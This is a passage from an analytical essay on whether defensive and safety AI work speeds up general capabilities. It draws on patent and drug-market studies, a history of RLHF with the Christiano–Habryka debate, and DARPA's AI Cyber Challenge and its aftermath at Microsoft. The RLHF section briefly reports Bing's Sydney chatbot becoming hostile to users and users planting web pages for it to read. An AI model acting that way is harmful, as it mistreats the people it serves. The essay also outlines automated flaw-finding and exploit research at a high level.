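Some American states add their own money when a local firm wins one of these grants, and others add nothing. The matching is not competitive, so state officials don't pick the most promising firms. Two similar firms can win similar federal grants but have different amounts to spend because they are in different states. The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* describes how an earlier version of the study used these differences. Myers and Lanahan matched the wording of the department's topics to patent classes, then compared states with and without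 matching grants. This helped them rule out the possibility that the department had chosen topics in which inventors were already active.

For every patent that the funded firms produced, others who benefited from the spillovers produced three more, about 60% of them in the United States. Lanahan and Myers gave a similar figure in an earlier abstract, attributing roughly 80% of the additional patents to inventors who had not directly received a grant.

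Many studies of spillovers follow citations from one patent to another, which misses anyone who borrows an idea without citing its source. Myers and Lanahan's method doesn't rely on citations, so it is better suited to assessing the tooling channel, where companies rarely disclose whose methods they have reused. Their estimate is also meant to count only patents that would not have existed without the funding. In the accounting rule, it therefore covers the size of the flow and the additional share together (F × A).

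Lanahan and Myers did not estimate how relevant the extra patents were to offence. Many of those patents were in technologies substantially different from those the department wanted to support. A funder therefore can't rule out offensive uses by checking that the project's own topic is harmless. But knowledge that spreads widely will mostly end up in fields unrelated to attack. Lanahan and Myers also found that producing a patent in a chosen technology costs much more than producing a patent of any kind. A charity that pays for a narrow defensive invention may also be paying for many other inventions.

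Patents miss most datasets, much software and nearly everything people learn without writing it down, and a simple count gives trivial and important patents equal weight. A public dataset might spread further than a patented invention because users don't have to negotiate a licence. The comparison between states could mislead if the states that introduced matching grants were also trying to attract inventors in other ways at the time.

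### More customers, more new drugs

The best evidence on the demand channel comes from medicine. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) study how the number of new drugs responds when the market for a type of drug grows.

Their model explains why it should respond. The company with the best drug of a given type earns a yearly profit π until a rival invents a better one. If new drugs arrive at a rate of n a year and the interest rate is r, then owning the best drug is worth

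V = π / (r + n)

Suppose that each dollar of research produces new drugs at a rate δ. Companies will keep adding research until another dollar brings in only a dollar of expected value, which happens when δV = 1. Putting the two equations together gives

n = δπ − r

Profit is a fixed share of sales in the model. When the interest rate is close to zero, a 1% larger market should therefore produce about 1% more new drugs, an elasticity of 1.

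Testing this is hard because good drugs enlarge their own markets. Acemoglu and Linn avoided the problem by using the ageing of the baby-boom generation. They used a survey of about 28,000 Americans a year from 1996 to 1998 to calculate what share of its income each age group spent on each type of drug. They held those shares fixed and multiplied them by each age group's total income in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000. The resulting "potential market" changes over time only when age groups grow, shrink or become richer, not when a better drug appears.

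They compared these potential markets with US Food and Drug Administration approvals across 33 categories of drug. A 1% larger potential market was associated with 3.8% more new non-generic drugs and 3.5% more drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market. Both figures are far above the 1% the model predicts, but actual use of a type of drug also rose by about 4% for every 1% rise in its potential market. Both measures of new drugs therefore rose by about 0.9% for every 1% rise in actual use, which is close to the prediction.

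The result held up when the authors allowed for public research funding and for the years of life lost to each disease. But when they gave every category equal weight, the estimate for all non-generic drugs fell to 1.8 and was no longer statistically significant. When they excluded antibiotics, neither estimate was significant.

The paper's main estimates compare drug categories with one another in the same period, so they measure where research goes, not how much there is in total. A footnote reports that when the authors removed the adjustment for each period, the elasticity dropped from 3.8 to 0.22 for all non-generic drugs, and from 3.5 to 0.41 for those with new ingredients. The authors warn that other changes over time explain at least part of the drop. Still, the drop matters for the demand channel because it suggests that a growing market mostly attracts research that would otherwise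 have gone into something else.

The number of drugs with new ingredients seemed to respond more strongly to the size of the market five years later than to its current size, although the estimate is imprecise. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, companies may be responding to the customers they expect one or two decades ahead. Expected spending on defensive AI could similarly influence what companies develop before anyone has bought anything.

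Acemoglu and Linn also describe a study by Amy Finkelstein that is closer to defensive spending. She looked at three policies that made certain vaccines more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all American infants against hepatitis B and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu vaccinations. Companies responded by starting significantly more clinical trials of new vaccines against the diseases those policies covered.

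### An extra billion dollars for cyber defence

The two kinds of elasticity imply very different effects from the same purchase. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers spend $200 billion a year on AI, including $10 billion on cyber defence, and defenders then increase their spending by $1 billion. The cyber-defence market grows by 10%, so an elasticity of 0.9 implies 9% more new cyber-defence products.

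The AI market as a whole has grown by only 0.5%. The table shows how this would change the pace of AI progress if progress were proportional to the number of new products. The first two rows use the elasticities without the adjustment for each period, and the third uses the model's prediction.

| Elasticity | Increase in new AI products | Extra progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.11% | about 10 hours' worth |
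| 0.41 | 0.21% | about 18 hours' worth |
| 1 | 0.50% | about 44 hours' worth |

This fits Forethought's view that a single application has very little effect on the overall pace of AI. The estimate is based on the assumptions that AI companies respond to revenue as drug companies do, that a rise in actual spending has the same effect as a rise in the potential market, and that all of the $1 billion is new spending. If customers took half of it from their budgets for other AI products, the figures in the table would halve.

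The 9% may matter more to attackers than the hours do, because it represents researchers and computing power moving towards finding and exploiting software weaknesses, where relevance to offence (R) is much higher than for AI in general. A small change in the total can therefore accompany a substantial change in what the systems are good at.

### Applying the estimates to AI

The drug figures may understate the spillover because drug research is easy to direct. Money from heart patients mostly pays for heart drugs, though research on high blood pressure and angina occasionally leads elsewhere, as it did with Viagra. An AI lab, by contrast, can use revenue from cyber defenders to train one general model that it sells to everybody. The 9% and the 0.5% would then be harder to separate, because the same training run could serve the defenders and improve the model for all other users. In that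 respect a lab is more like IBM, which built up its general computer business while it depended heavily on military orders.

Crowding out through wages is probably stronger in AI, at least for the most specialised work, because few people have experience of training the largest models. A new defensive programme can't quickly add to their number, so a larger share of its money would go into higher pay and more of its hires would come from other employers. This may not apply to the rest of the workforce, because a good programmer can learn to build software around an existing model much faster than a chemist can become an aeronautical engineer.

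Computing power is a second bottleneck, and none of the four studies deals with anything quite like it. Goolsbee could treat research spending as mostly salaries, but an AI lab also needs huge numbers of specialised chips. When chips are scarce, an extra researcher adds less because experiments have to wait. Extra revenue also adds less, since part of it only raises the price of chips. A defensive project that rents a large cluster may also keep it from a lab that would have used it for general models, which adds to D. Over several years chip makers can build more factories, so some of the defenders' money may increase the supply of chips for everyone.

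To test how well Goolsbee's result applies to defensive AI, a researcher could track the pay and job moves of AI specialists around the start of a large defensive programme. Ideally, a political event would have determined the programme's timing, and some specialists would have had skills it didn't need. Comparing them with specialists whose skills it did need would show how much of the money went into wages. Following both groups for several more years would show where they went to work afterwards.

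Even a good answer to that question would not show whether the research was relevant to offence, which none of the four studies measures. A new bomber engine and a new radar both count as defence research, and an industrial patent counts the same whether or not it helps someone build a weapon. In a later paper on the federal programme of small-business grants, Myers, Lanahan and Johnson encourage evaluators to consider what is invented as well as who invents it. For AI, that would mean testing whether a model improved with defensive funding had become better at attacking systems, and by how much.

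## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: a safety technique that became a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. Between 2017 and 2020, safety researchers at OpenAI turned it into a practical way to train language models, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT. In early 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led much of that work, argued publicly with a critic about how much RLHF had sped up AI development. Both gave numerical estimates, so readers can see where they disagreed.

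### Comparisons, scores and training

Huyen (2023), explaining how OpenAI developed ChatGPT, describes a language model as a "completion machine". Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, and it then produces a likely continuation of any text it is given. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

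The next phase is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. RLHF usually comes after that. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people choose the ones they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, called the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

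P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to 88% if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model moves too far from its supervised version. Without the penalty, the language model tends to drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

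RLHF has two practical advantages over imitation. Choosing the better of two answers is easier than writing a good one, and a reward model can score far more answers than people could read. In a simpler method that falls between imitation and RLHF, people rate the model's own answers and the developer fine-tunes the model on the best of them, without a reward model.

### From a safety project to ChatGPT

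In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on the method. Since 2015 or earlier, he had thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into problems, because people can't always tell whether an action will have good results, and a system might behave well until it could do damage faster than anyone could respond. He was more interested in methods that might fix these problems, such as iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help a person judge questions too hard for that person alone.

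But most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took no interest in its deeper problems. He built the basic version partly to get them working on the fixes, which also depended on learning from expensive feedback.

When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered simulating the feedback with an algorithm. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing, and the first project went surprisingly well. A prototype with a small language model that year did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, whose later move to DeepMind Ngo mentions, joined in mid-2017 and was convinced that language models were the most important place to study alignment. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune them, and it completed its first RLHF project in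 2019. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for large language models because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time.

After Irving left, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the work of applying it, which became a separate team's job and produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. The podcast TalkRL lists 20 authors for the InstructGPT paper, including Christiano, Lowe and John Schulman, whose team Christiano believes built ChatGPT. Another is Jan Leike, who took over the safety team when Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

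OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) names two other prominent chatbots that used the method, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude. Under the accounting rule, this counts as a flow through the tooling channel, although much of the method moved into products along with the people who developed it.

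### The $10 billion guess

In his post, published about two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue, that imitation worked nearly as well, and that others would have adopted the method as it became more valuable. He expected safety research in general to cause only a small part of AI progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed AI up.

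Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success because he thought it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation. He said he had been warning people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and that defenders of the work had mostly denied this.

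Christiano found the $10 billion unreasonable. AI investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising effectiveness of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), and many other factors. Christiano thought that if each of these factors got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, their effects would add up to far more than the variation to be explained.

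Habryka then explained his $10 billion figure. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including large companies' internal spending. He guessed that the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that the success of particular products explained half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. His $10 billion was between 8% and 20% of that amount. He thought this share was about right for the biggest AI product in years, and said that even 40% would not seem crazy.

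Most of this disagreement disappeared once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment. Ten billion dollars is 2% of $500 billion and 5% of $200 billion, and Christiano was probably happy to accept an increase of that size. He also pointed out, in Habryka's defence, that when causes are independent, their variances add up, not their sizes. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

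Another commenter thought the total was much too high, because a big technology company would have needed roughly 55,000 people working on AI to invest $50 billion in it in 2023, when such companies had 100,000 to 200,000 employees. The commenter guessed $50 billion for all the major companies together. A lower total would make the same $10 billion a larger share, but it would also weaken the case for the $10 billion figure, which Habryka had defended as a share of the larger total.

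A few days later, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. A commenter under Christiano's post, apparently Habryka, quoted this news and raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, which would make it $15 billion, or 3% to 7.5% of the total. User numbers are only indirect evidence about investment, and neither man had data on what investors would have done without ChatGPT.

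### From dollars to weeks

Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment might bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all intellectual work, by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, he expected less than one week. He estimated that the ChatGPT release overall brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

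Habryka's range is eight times Christiano's one to two weeks, and most of the gap comes from a single assumption. Habryka thought that much of the money ChatGPT attracted would go directly into building AGI, whereas most AI investment goes into applications. He therefore guessed that each of these dollars would speed up AGI three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, which turns one to two weeks into three to ten weeks. The rest of the gap comes from his expectation that the new money would attract more money, and from a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

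The table shows a simpler calculation as a check on these figures. It assumes that the extra investment lasts one year and speeds up progress only during that year. The first two rows use the lower elasticities from Acemoglu and Linn's study of new drugs, which are only a rough guide because they relate new products to market size rather than investment.

| Speed-up from 1% more investment | Investment rises by 2% | Investment rises by 5% |
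|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 1.6 days | 4 days |
| 0.41% | 3 days | 7.5 days |
| 1% | 7 days | 18 days |
| 1%, with each new dollar counted three times | 22 days | 55 days |
| 1%, with each new dollar counted five times | 37 days | 91 days |

Christiano's figure of less than a week for a one-year increase fits the first two rows reasonably well. Habryka's 8 weeks is about the same as the 55 days in the fourth row, but the largest number in the table is 13 weeks, so the extra investment would have to be larger or last longer than a year to reach 16 weeks.

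Christiano also thought a week of delay would be worth less than it sounds. If AI companies held back for a while, people would underestimate what the systems could do, and spending might later rise faster from a lower starting point. He expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones, so extra time in 2018 would have helped them less than extra time later. Habryka was more worried about the number of competitors, which a count of weeks doesn't include. He thought two huge companies racing each other would be less careful than the existing labs and would make AI harder to regulate.

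### How much of ChatGPT's success was RLHF?

These estimates are all for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which would make the method responsible for at least 4 to 8 of the weeks he estimated. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good examples of dialogue instead. He thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was made for conversation with ordinary users and was easy to try, and that the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was.

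The commenters tried to settle this by comparing two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Both came from the same improved base model, GPT-3.5, but only text-davinci-003 had full RLHF with a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year said the big jump came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests, where it had to pass for a person in conversation, but felt on ChatGPT's first day that the new model was much better at dialogue.

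The comparison probably understates what human feedback contributed. OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-002 on the answers that human reviewers rated highest, so the two models differ mainly in the reward model and the reinforcement learning. If that simpler procedure counts as part of the same line of research, the research also deserves some credit for the earlier jump from GPT-3. But the base model improved in that jump too, so Habryka was wrong to treat RLHF as the only substantial change.

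Habryka found further evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot, codenamed Sydney, became hostile in some long conversations. Fortune (2023) reported that an earlier version had told a user in India "You are irrelevant and doomed" months before the public release. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said such behaviour was impossible to discover in the lab.

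Willison's *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* summarises an explanation by the writer Gwern Branwen, who suspected that Microsoft had licensed an advanced model from OpenAI without the RLHF used for ChatGPT, then rushed it out to beat Google. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed that the next-best training method produced an "economically unviable" result.

This evidence has several problems. Microsoft later confirmed that Sydney ran on an early version of GPT-4, so the two chatbots had different base models. Sydney also read search results during conversations, and some users deliberately published pages for it to find. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply done its supervised training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though both lacked full RLHF. Habryka was sceptical, and offered to bet that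 if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with supervised training alone, Sydney's failures would stay substantially worse than ChatGPT's. Later press accounts conflict about whether Microsoft had used RLHF before the launch.

One commenter suggested how Christiano and Habryka could both be partly right. RLHF might do little to improve a model's good answers but much more to prevent bad ones, and companies may decide whether to release a product largely by its worst behaviour. In that case, average scores would not reflect most of the method's commercial value. The training that stops a chatbot from insulting customers can also teach it to refuse requests from attackers. RLHF may therefore have brought in money for stronger models while making each released model somewhat less useful to criminals.

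### Who else would have done it

Christiano was sure that somebody would have adopted RLHF eventually. Schulman was an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have used RLHF or something equally good without the earlier safety work. Habryka replied that Schulman had safety motives of his own and might have stayed away if someone had made a strong case that RLHF would help commercialise AI. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

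Habryka also pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from the same group. The gap was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. DeepMind's Sparrow is a weak counterexample because Irving helped make it.

Amodei, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic was unsure how safe the technology was and did not want to start a race. It therefore had a similar product at about the same time as OpenAI, and if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, the public might have seen something like it within months. But this does not show that anyone outside the safety community was close to having one. It fits Ngo's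 complaint that the "someone else" who would have done the work was usually another safety researcher.

If others would soon have developed RLHF anyway, developing it early did less harm but also had less safety benefit. A commenter under the post argued that the work would then have been neutral overall. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters. His case depends on timing. Safety researchers could use RLHF from 2017, when it had almost no commercial value, and he expected other developers to have it anyway by the time it was worth a lot of money. On that view, the benefits came from the early years, and the harm was limited to the effects of whatever lead remained in late 2022. If the rest of the industry was still a year behind then, the harm could be much larger.

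The early years also produced less than Christiano had hoped. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected more ambitious methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. He considered this the strongest argument against the value of the early work, because researchers could have waited for stronger models and spent the time on something else.

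### The people who trained the models

Christiano thought RLHF itself was a weaker argument for harm than the fact that people who cared about safety had helped to train large language models. This is the talent channel, and it could have had a large effect even if no product had ever used RLHF.

In a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, transcribed by Coconote, Amodei says that RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the existing models were not smart enough for it to work on. Another co-founder adds that the scaling research was part of the work of the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, which wanted to forecast AI trends so that others would take the team and its concerns seriously. In a Fortune (2023) interview, Amodei describes a group inside OpenAI who believed, more than most of their colleagues, that models would keep improving with more computing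 power. They also believed that scale alone was not enough, and they left to found Anthropic.

If Amodei's recollection is accurate, RLHF contributed to AI progress years before ChatGPT by giving safety researchers a reason to want bigger models. But he was speaking long afterwards, as the head of a company whose strategy depends on combining safety with scale. Much of what made GPT-3 possible also came from outside safety research, including the transformer, invented at Google, and Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training transformers to predict text.

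In a footnote to his post, Christiano makes what he calls a wild guess about his own effect on AI progress. He puts himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top 10. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

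A few days is a small effect, but he was not the only safety researcher at OpenAI. If 20 people with similar motives had each had the same effect, the total would be about 88 days, or more than 12 weeks. The figure of 20 is invented, and adding up their effects ignores the people who would have replaced them and the ways they depended on each other's work. Still, the sum shows how the talent channel could have been as large as Habryka's estimate for the whole of ChatGPT, even if each person's estimate of their own effect was modest.

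### Later training methods

Developers have since found ways to do without parts of RLHF. In 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The method is simpler to run than RLHF, which fits Christiano's expectation that something else would have worked about as well. But its inventors derived it from RLHF's mathematical objective, so they might not have found it as soon without the earlier work.

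In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem was correct. R1-Zero became very good at maths and programming without human comparisons, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the main model, DeepSeek added supervised examples and, for open-ended requests, reward models meant to reflect human preferences.

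By 2025, developers could replace human feedback for tasks with answers that a computer can check, but DeepSeek still found human preferences useful for making a pleasant general assistant. ChatGPT was a general assistant, and DeepSeek's R1 came more than two years after it and started from a much stronger base model, so R1 is weak evidence about what OpenAI could have released in November 2022 without RLHF.

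## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: where the code and the people went

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year US government competition to make open-source software safer. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and hospitals, banks and public utilities all depend on it. The competition began outside the AI industry, unlike RLHF, which came from a research team inside a company that also sold AI. The organisers required teams that took prize money to publish what they built. About six months after the final, several members of the winning team were working for Microsoft. The competition therefore offers a test of both the tooling and talent channels.

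DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, which is software that finds and repairs security flaws in programs without human help. In a similar DARPA contest from 2014 to 2016, the Cyber Grand Challenge, the teams' systems also attacked each other, but AIxCC did not include attacks. Its teams worked on real programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl, into which the organisers had inserted flaws.

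### Prizes, points and results

Of the 42 teams that entered, seven reached the final. Each finalist received $2 million to spend a year improving its system (Trail of Bits, 2025). Team Atlanta, which combined Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize in August 2025. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million, and Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* puts the competition's total prize money at $30.5 million.

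According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the frontier labs Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in language model credits for the final, along with technical help. Microsoft provided cloud computing for the semifinal. Google staff also helped design the challenges and, as Google (2024) describes, built their own cyber reasoning system to test them, so Google was learning to build these systems before any finalist had published one.

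The competition added very little demand for the AI labs' models. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the finalists' total spending in the last round at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models, for which the labs had donated credits. The teams used far more while developing their systems. In Microsoft's interview *From research to reality*, Taesoo Kim, a Georgia Tech professor whose students made up much of Team Atlanta, says the team used over 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that labs charge for) of a single OpenAI model. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million, 100 billion tokens would cost $1 million, which is too little to affect a lab's plans.

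*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final by organisers and competitors, explains the scoring. A team earned one or two points for a proof of vulnerability, which is an input that makes the program crash or misbehave, and three to six for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. It could also earn up to one point for judging whether a warning from another tool was correct, and up to seven for linking the proof, patch and warning that belonged to the same flaw. Teams lost points for wrong links and earned more for early answers, and frequent mistakes reduced their total. A patch was worth about three times as much as a proof of vulnerability, so the rules gave teams a strong reason to work on defence.

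The systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Better systems were probably only part of the reason, because the language models had also improved and the organisers had relaxed some technical restrictions.

The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues counted 25. Woeste reports that an outside company, Ada Logics, reproduced 27 issues while preparing to notify the maintainers of the open-source projects. Some of these were not security problems by the projects' own standards, and maintainers had already fixed others. DARPA's figure comes from the announcement it issued with the results, so later checking may explain much of the difference.

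### Language models and older tools

Fuzzing is the usual automatic way to find flaws. A fuzzer runs a program again and again with altered inputs, and keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code. Each run is fast and takes little computing power, but random changes rarely produce something as structured as a valid PDF file with a form inside it. A language model can work out from the code what kind of file the program accepts and write one.

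All seven finalists used fuzzers, and most had language models write short Python programs that generated starting inputs for them. Five teams also had language models pick out suspicious code and try to trigger a flaw there directly. Many systems shared results between the two methods. If a language model's input almost triggered a flaw, the fuzzer could alter the input until it did, and the fuzzer's records showed the language model which code the fuzzer had not yet reached.

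Repair depended much more on language models. A model proposed a change, and the system then rebuilt the program, reran the crashing input and usually ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model tried again. Even patches that passed could be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws to two simple repair agents and reviewed the patches by hand, they rejected 38% of one agent's passing patches and 46% of the other's. Some of these patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. About 84% of Team Atlanta's patches in the final were correct, but two other finalists got fewer than a third right.

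To see how much language models had added, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the 63 planted flaws. It found 34 of them, 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mainly thanks to language models. In 15 of those 22 cases, the organisers had considerably narrowed the search by telling the systems which code had recently changed. Fuzzing, an older method, could have found the other 32 of the finalists' 54 flaws, at least in a laboratory test that gave the fuzzer plenty of computing power and pointed it at the right parts of each program.

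Team Atlanta won largely because its system, Atlantis, kept running, while the second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied the standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Several of these researchers belonged to Team Atlanta or other finalists, so they had little reason to play down the winners' technical advances. If the estimate is right, much of what the teams learned was how to keep many tools and models working together for days. Some of that knowledge is in the published code, but the engineers probably took much of it with them when they left.

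### Who reused the code

According to *What's in the SOSS?*, a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation, DARPA required teams to publish their systems under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, the body that decides which licences count as open source. Four teams published their systems when the results were announced, and the other three did so later.

For months the code was hard to use. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls all seven systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Atlantis needed more than 20 cloud machines and relied on a competition environment that the organisers had shut down. The paper's description seems too strong for some of the others, because it also lists standalone versions of three systems and instructions for running a fourth locally. Most of the paper's authors had worked on Atlantis, and they were introducing a framework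 meant to solve the problem.

That framework, OSS-CRS, gives cyber reasoning systems a common way to run on an ordinary machine. Adapting the three main bug-finding parts of Atlantis to it took a little over eight person-days. The team then ran them on one 32-core computer against eight open-source projects, with a $50 limit on language model spending per run, and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious. OpenSSF took over OSS-CRS in April 2026 (Diecks 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). Georgia Tech says that Atlantis can now run on laptops.

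The code's dependence on a cloud system that no longer existed had also accidentally hindered attackers. People unfamiliar with the code would have needed more than eight days to remove that dependence, though a well-funded intelligence agency could have done it. OSS-CRS removed it for everyone, including people who could not have done so themselves.

The original teams account for much of the documented use since then. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, nine of which now have fixes. FuzzingBrain, a university team that reached the final, found 62 in 26 projects, and maintainers have patched 36. Another finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, found 12 in the Linux kernel and related software and 10 elsewhere.

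Other people have mostly reused the competition's work, which began as a way to repair software, for teaching and for measuring or improving AI. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge*, a student contest, uses Team Atlanta's evaluation software and so trains new people in the same skills. OpenSSF's *CRSBench* is a benchmark of 315 vulnerabilities, including some from the final, for systems that run on OSS-CRS. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) tests how well language models find bugs, and some of the bug reports it uses come from a later version of FuzzingBrain. According to Woeste, 42-b3yond-6ug is building a platform for training and evaluating models.

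Criminals and spies are unlikely to appear in such a list, because anyone can download open-source code anonymously, and an attacker who used Atlantis to find a flaw would keep quiet about it. The public record will therefore make reuse of the code look more defensive than it is, though the record can't be used to tell by how much.

### From Team Atlanta to Microsoft

Kim and several other members of Team Atlanta joined Microsoft around January 2026. He says in the interview that when they were considering which company to join after their victory, Microsoft appealed to them because it owns Windows and GitHub, one of the world's largest collections of code.

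"Several" may be a small share of the team, whose final report lists 46 names (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). Eight of them gave Georgia Tech as their only affiliation on research papers in February and March 2026. Kim also kept his professorship, so the university lost only part of his time.

Team Atlanta's example may not hold for all seven finalists. Trail of Bits and Theori were already security companies, so their prizes partly supported people who did this work for a living. Ze Sheng, who works on FuzzingBrain, was still at Texas A&M University in February 2026, and the FuzzingBrain and 42-b3yond-6ug teams have both kept improving their systems. This suggests that some of the talent stayed in defensive or academic work, but estimating how many team members moved to large AI companies would require a list of every team's members and their later jobs.

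At Microsoft, the former Team Atlanta members helped build a scanning system codenamed MDASH. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* explains how it works. MDASH first indexes a codebase and identifies the parts an attacker could reach. More than 100 specialised agents, which are language models with particular instructions and tools, then search for different kinds of flaw. Other agents argue for and against each suspected flaw, and the system merges duplicates. Finally, where possible, MDASH builds an input that triggers the flaw.

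This resembles the competition, where teams had to prove that a flaw was real and avoid reporting it twice. Kim says AIxCC influenced everything his group has done at Microsoft. He describes this influence as ideas and lessons, so it belongs mainly to the talent channel. The Atlantis code was already public, so Microsoft could have copied it without hiring anyone.

In May 2026, Microsoft announced that MDASH had helped its researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical. The system also found all 21 flaws planted in a private test program, with no false alarms. These are Microsoft's own figures for a product it wants to sell, but the 16 Windows vulnerabilities are public and customers have received fixes.

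Kim leads a newer group called Microsoft Security FORGE Labs. Microsoft says the name stands for "Frontier Offensive Research & Generative Exploitation", but Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* gives the last word as "Exploration". It also credits FORGE with developing MDASH, whereas Microsoft's announcement in May credited its Autonomous Code Security team. According to both accounts, the group that developed MDASH included former members of Team Atlanta.

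FORGE's research plans are a better guide to its purpose than its name, because security companies often use "offensive" for attacks on their own or their customers' systems, made to find weaknesses first. Kim wants to automate the step from crashing a program to taking control of it, which turns a flaw into a usable attack. He says this will show how serious a flaw is and whether a patch blocks the attack. He also wants MDASH to work on programs without their source code, such as many Windows device drivers. Attackers would value both abilities, because they need working attacks and often have to study commercial software without its source code.

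### The help given to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash

Members of Kim's group also contributed to MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Microsoft released on 27 July 2026. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) describes it as the first security model Microsoft trained in-house. Kim says his group worked closely with Microsoft's AI team to design the training environment, an automatically scored simulated task in which a model learns by trial and error. The group also supplied data from earlier scans of Microsoft's internal projects.

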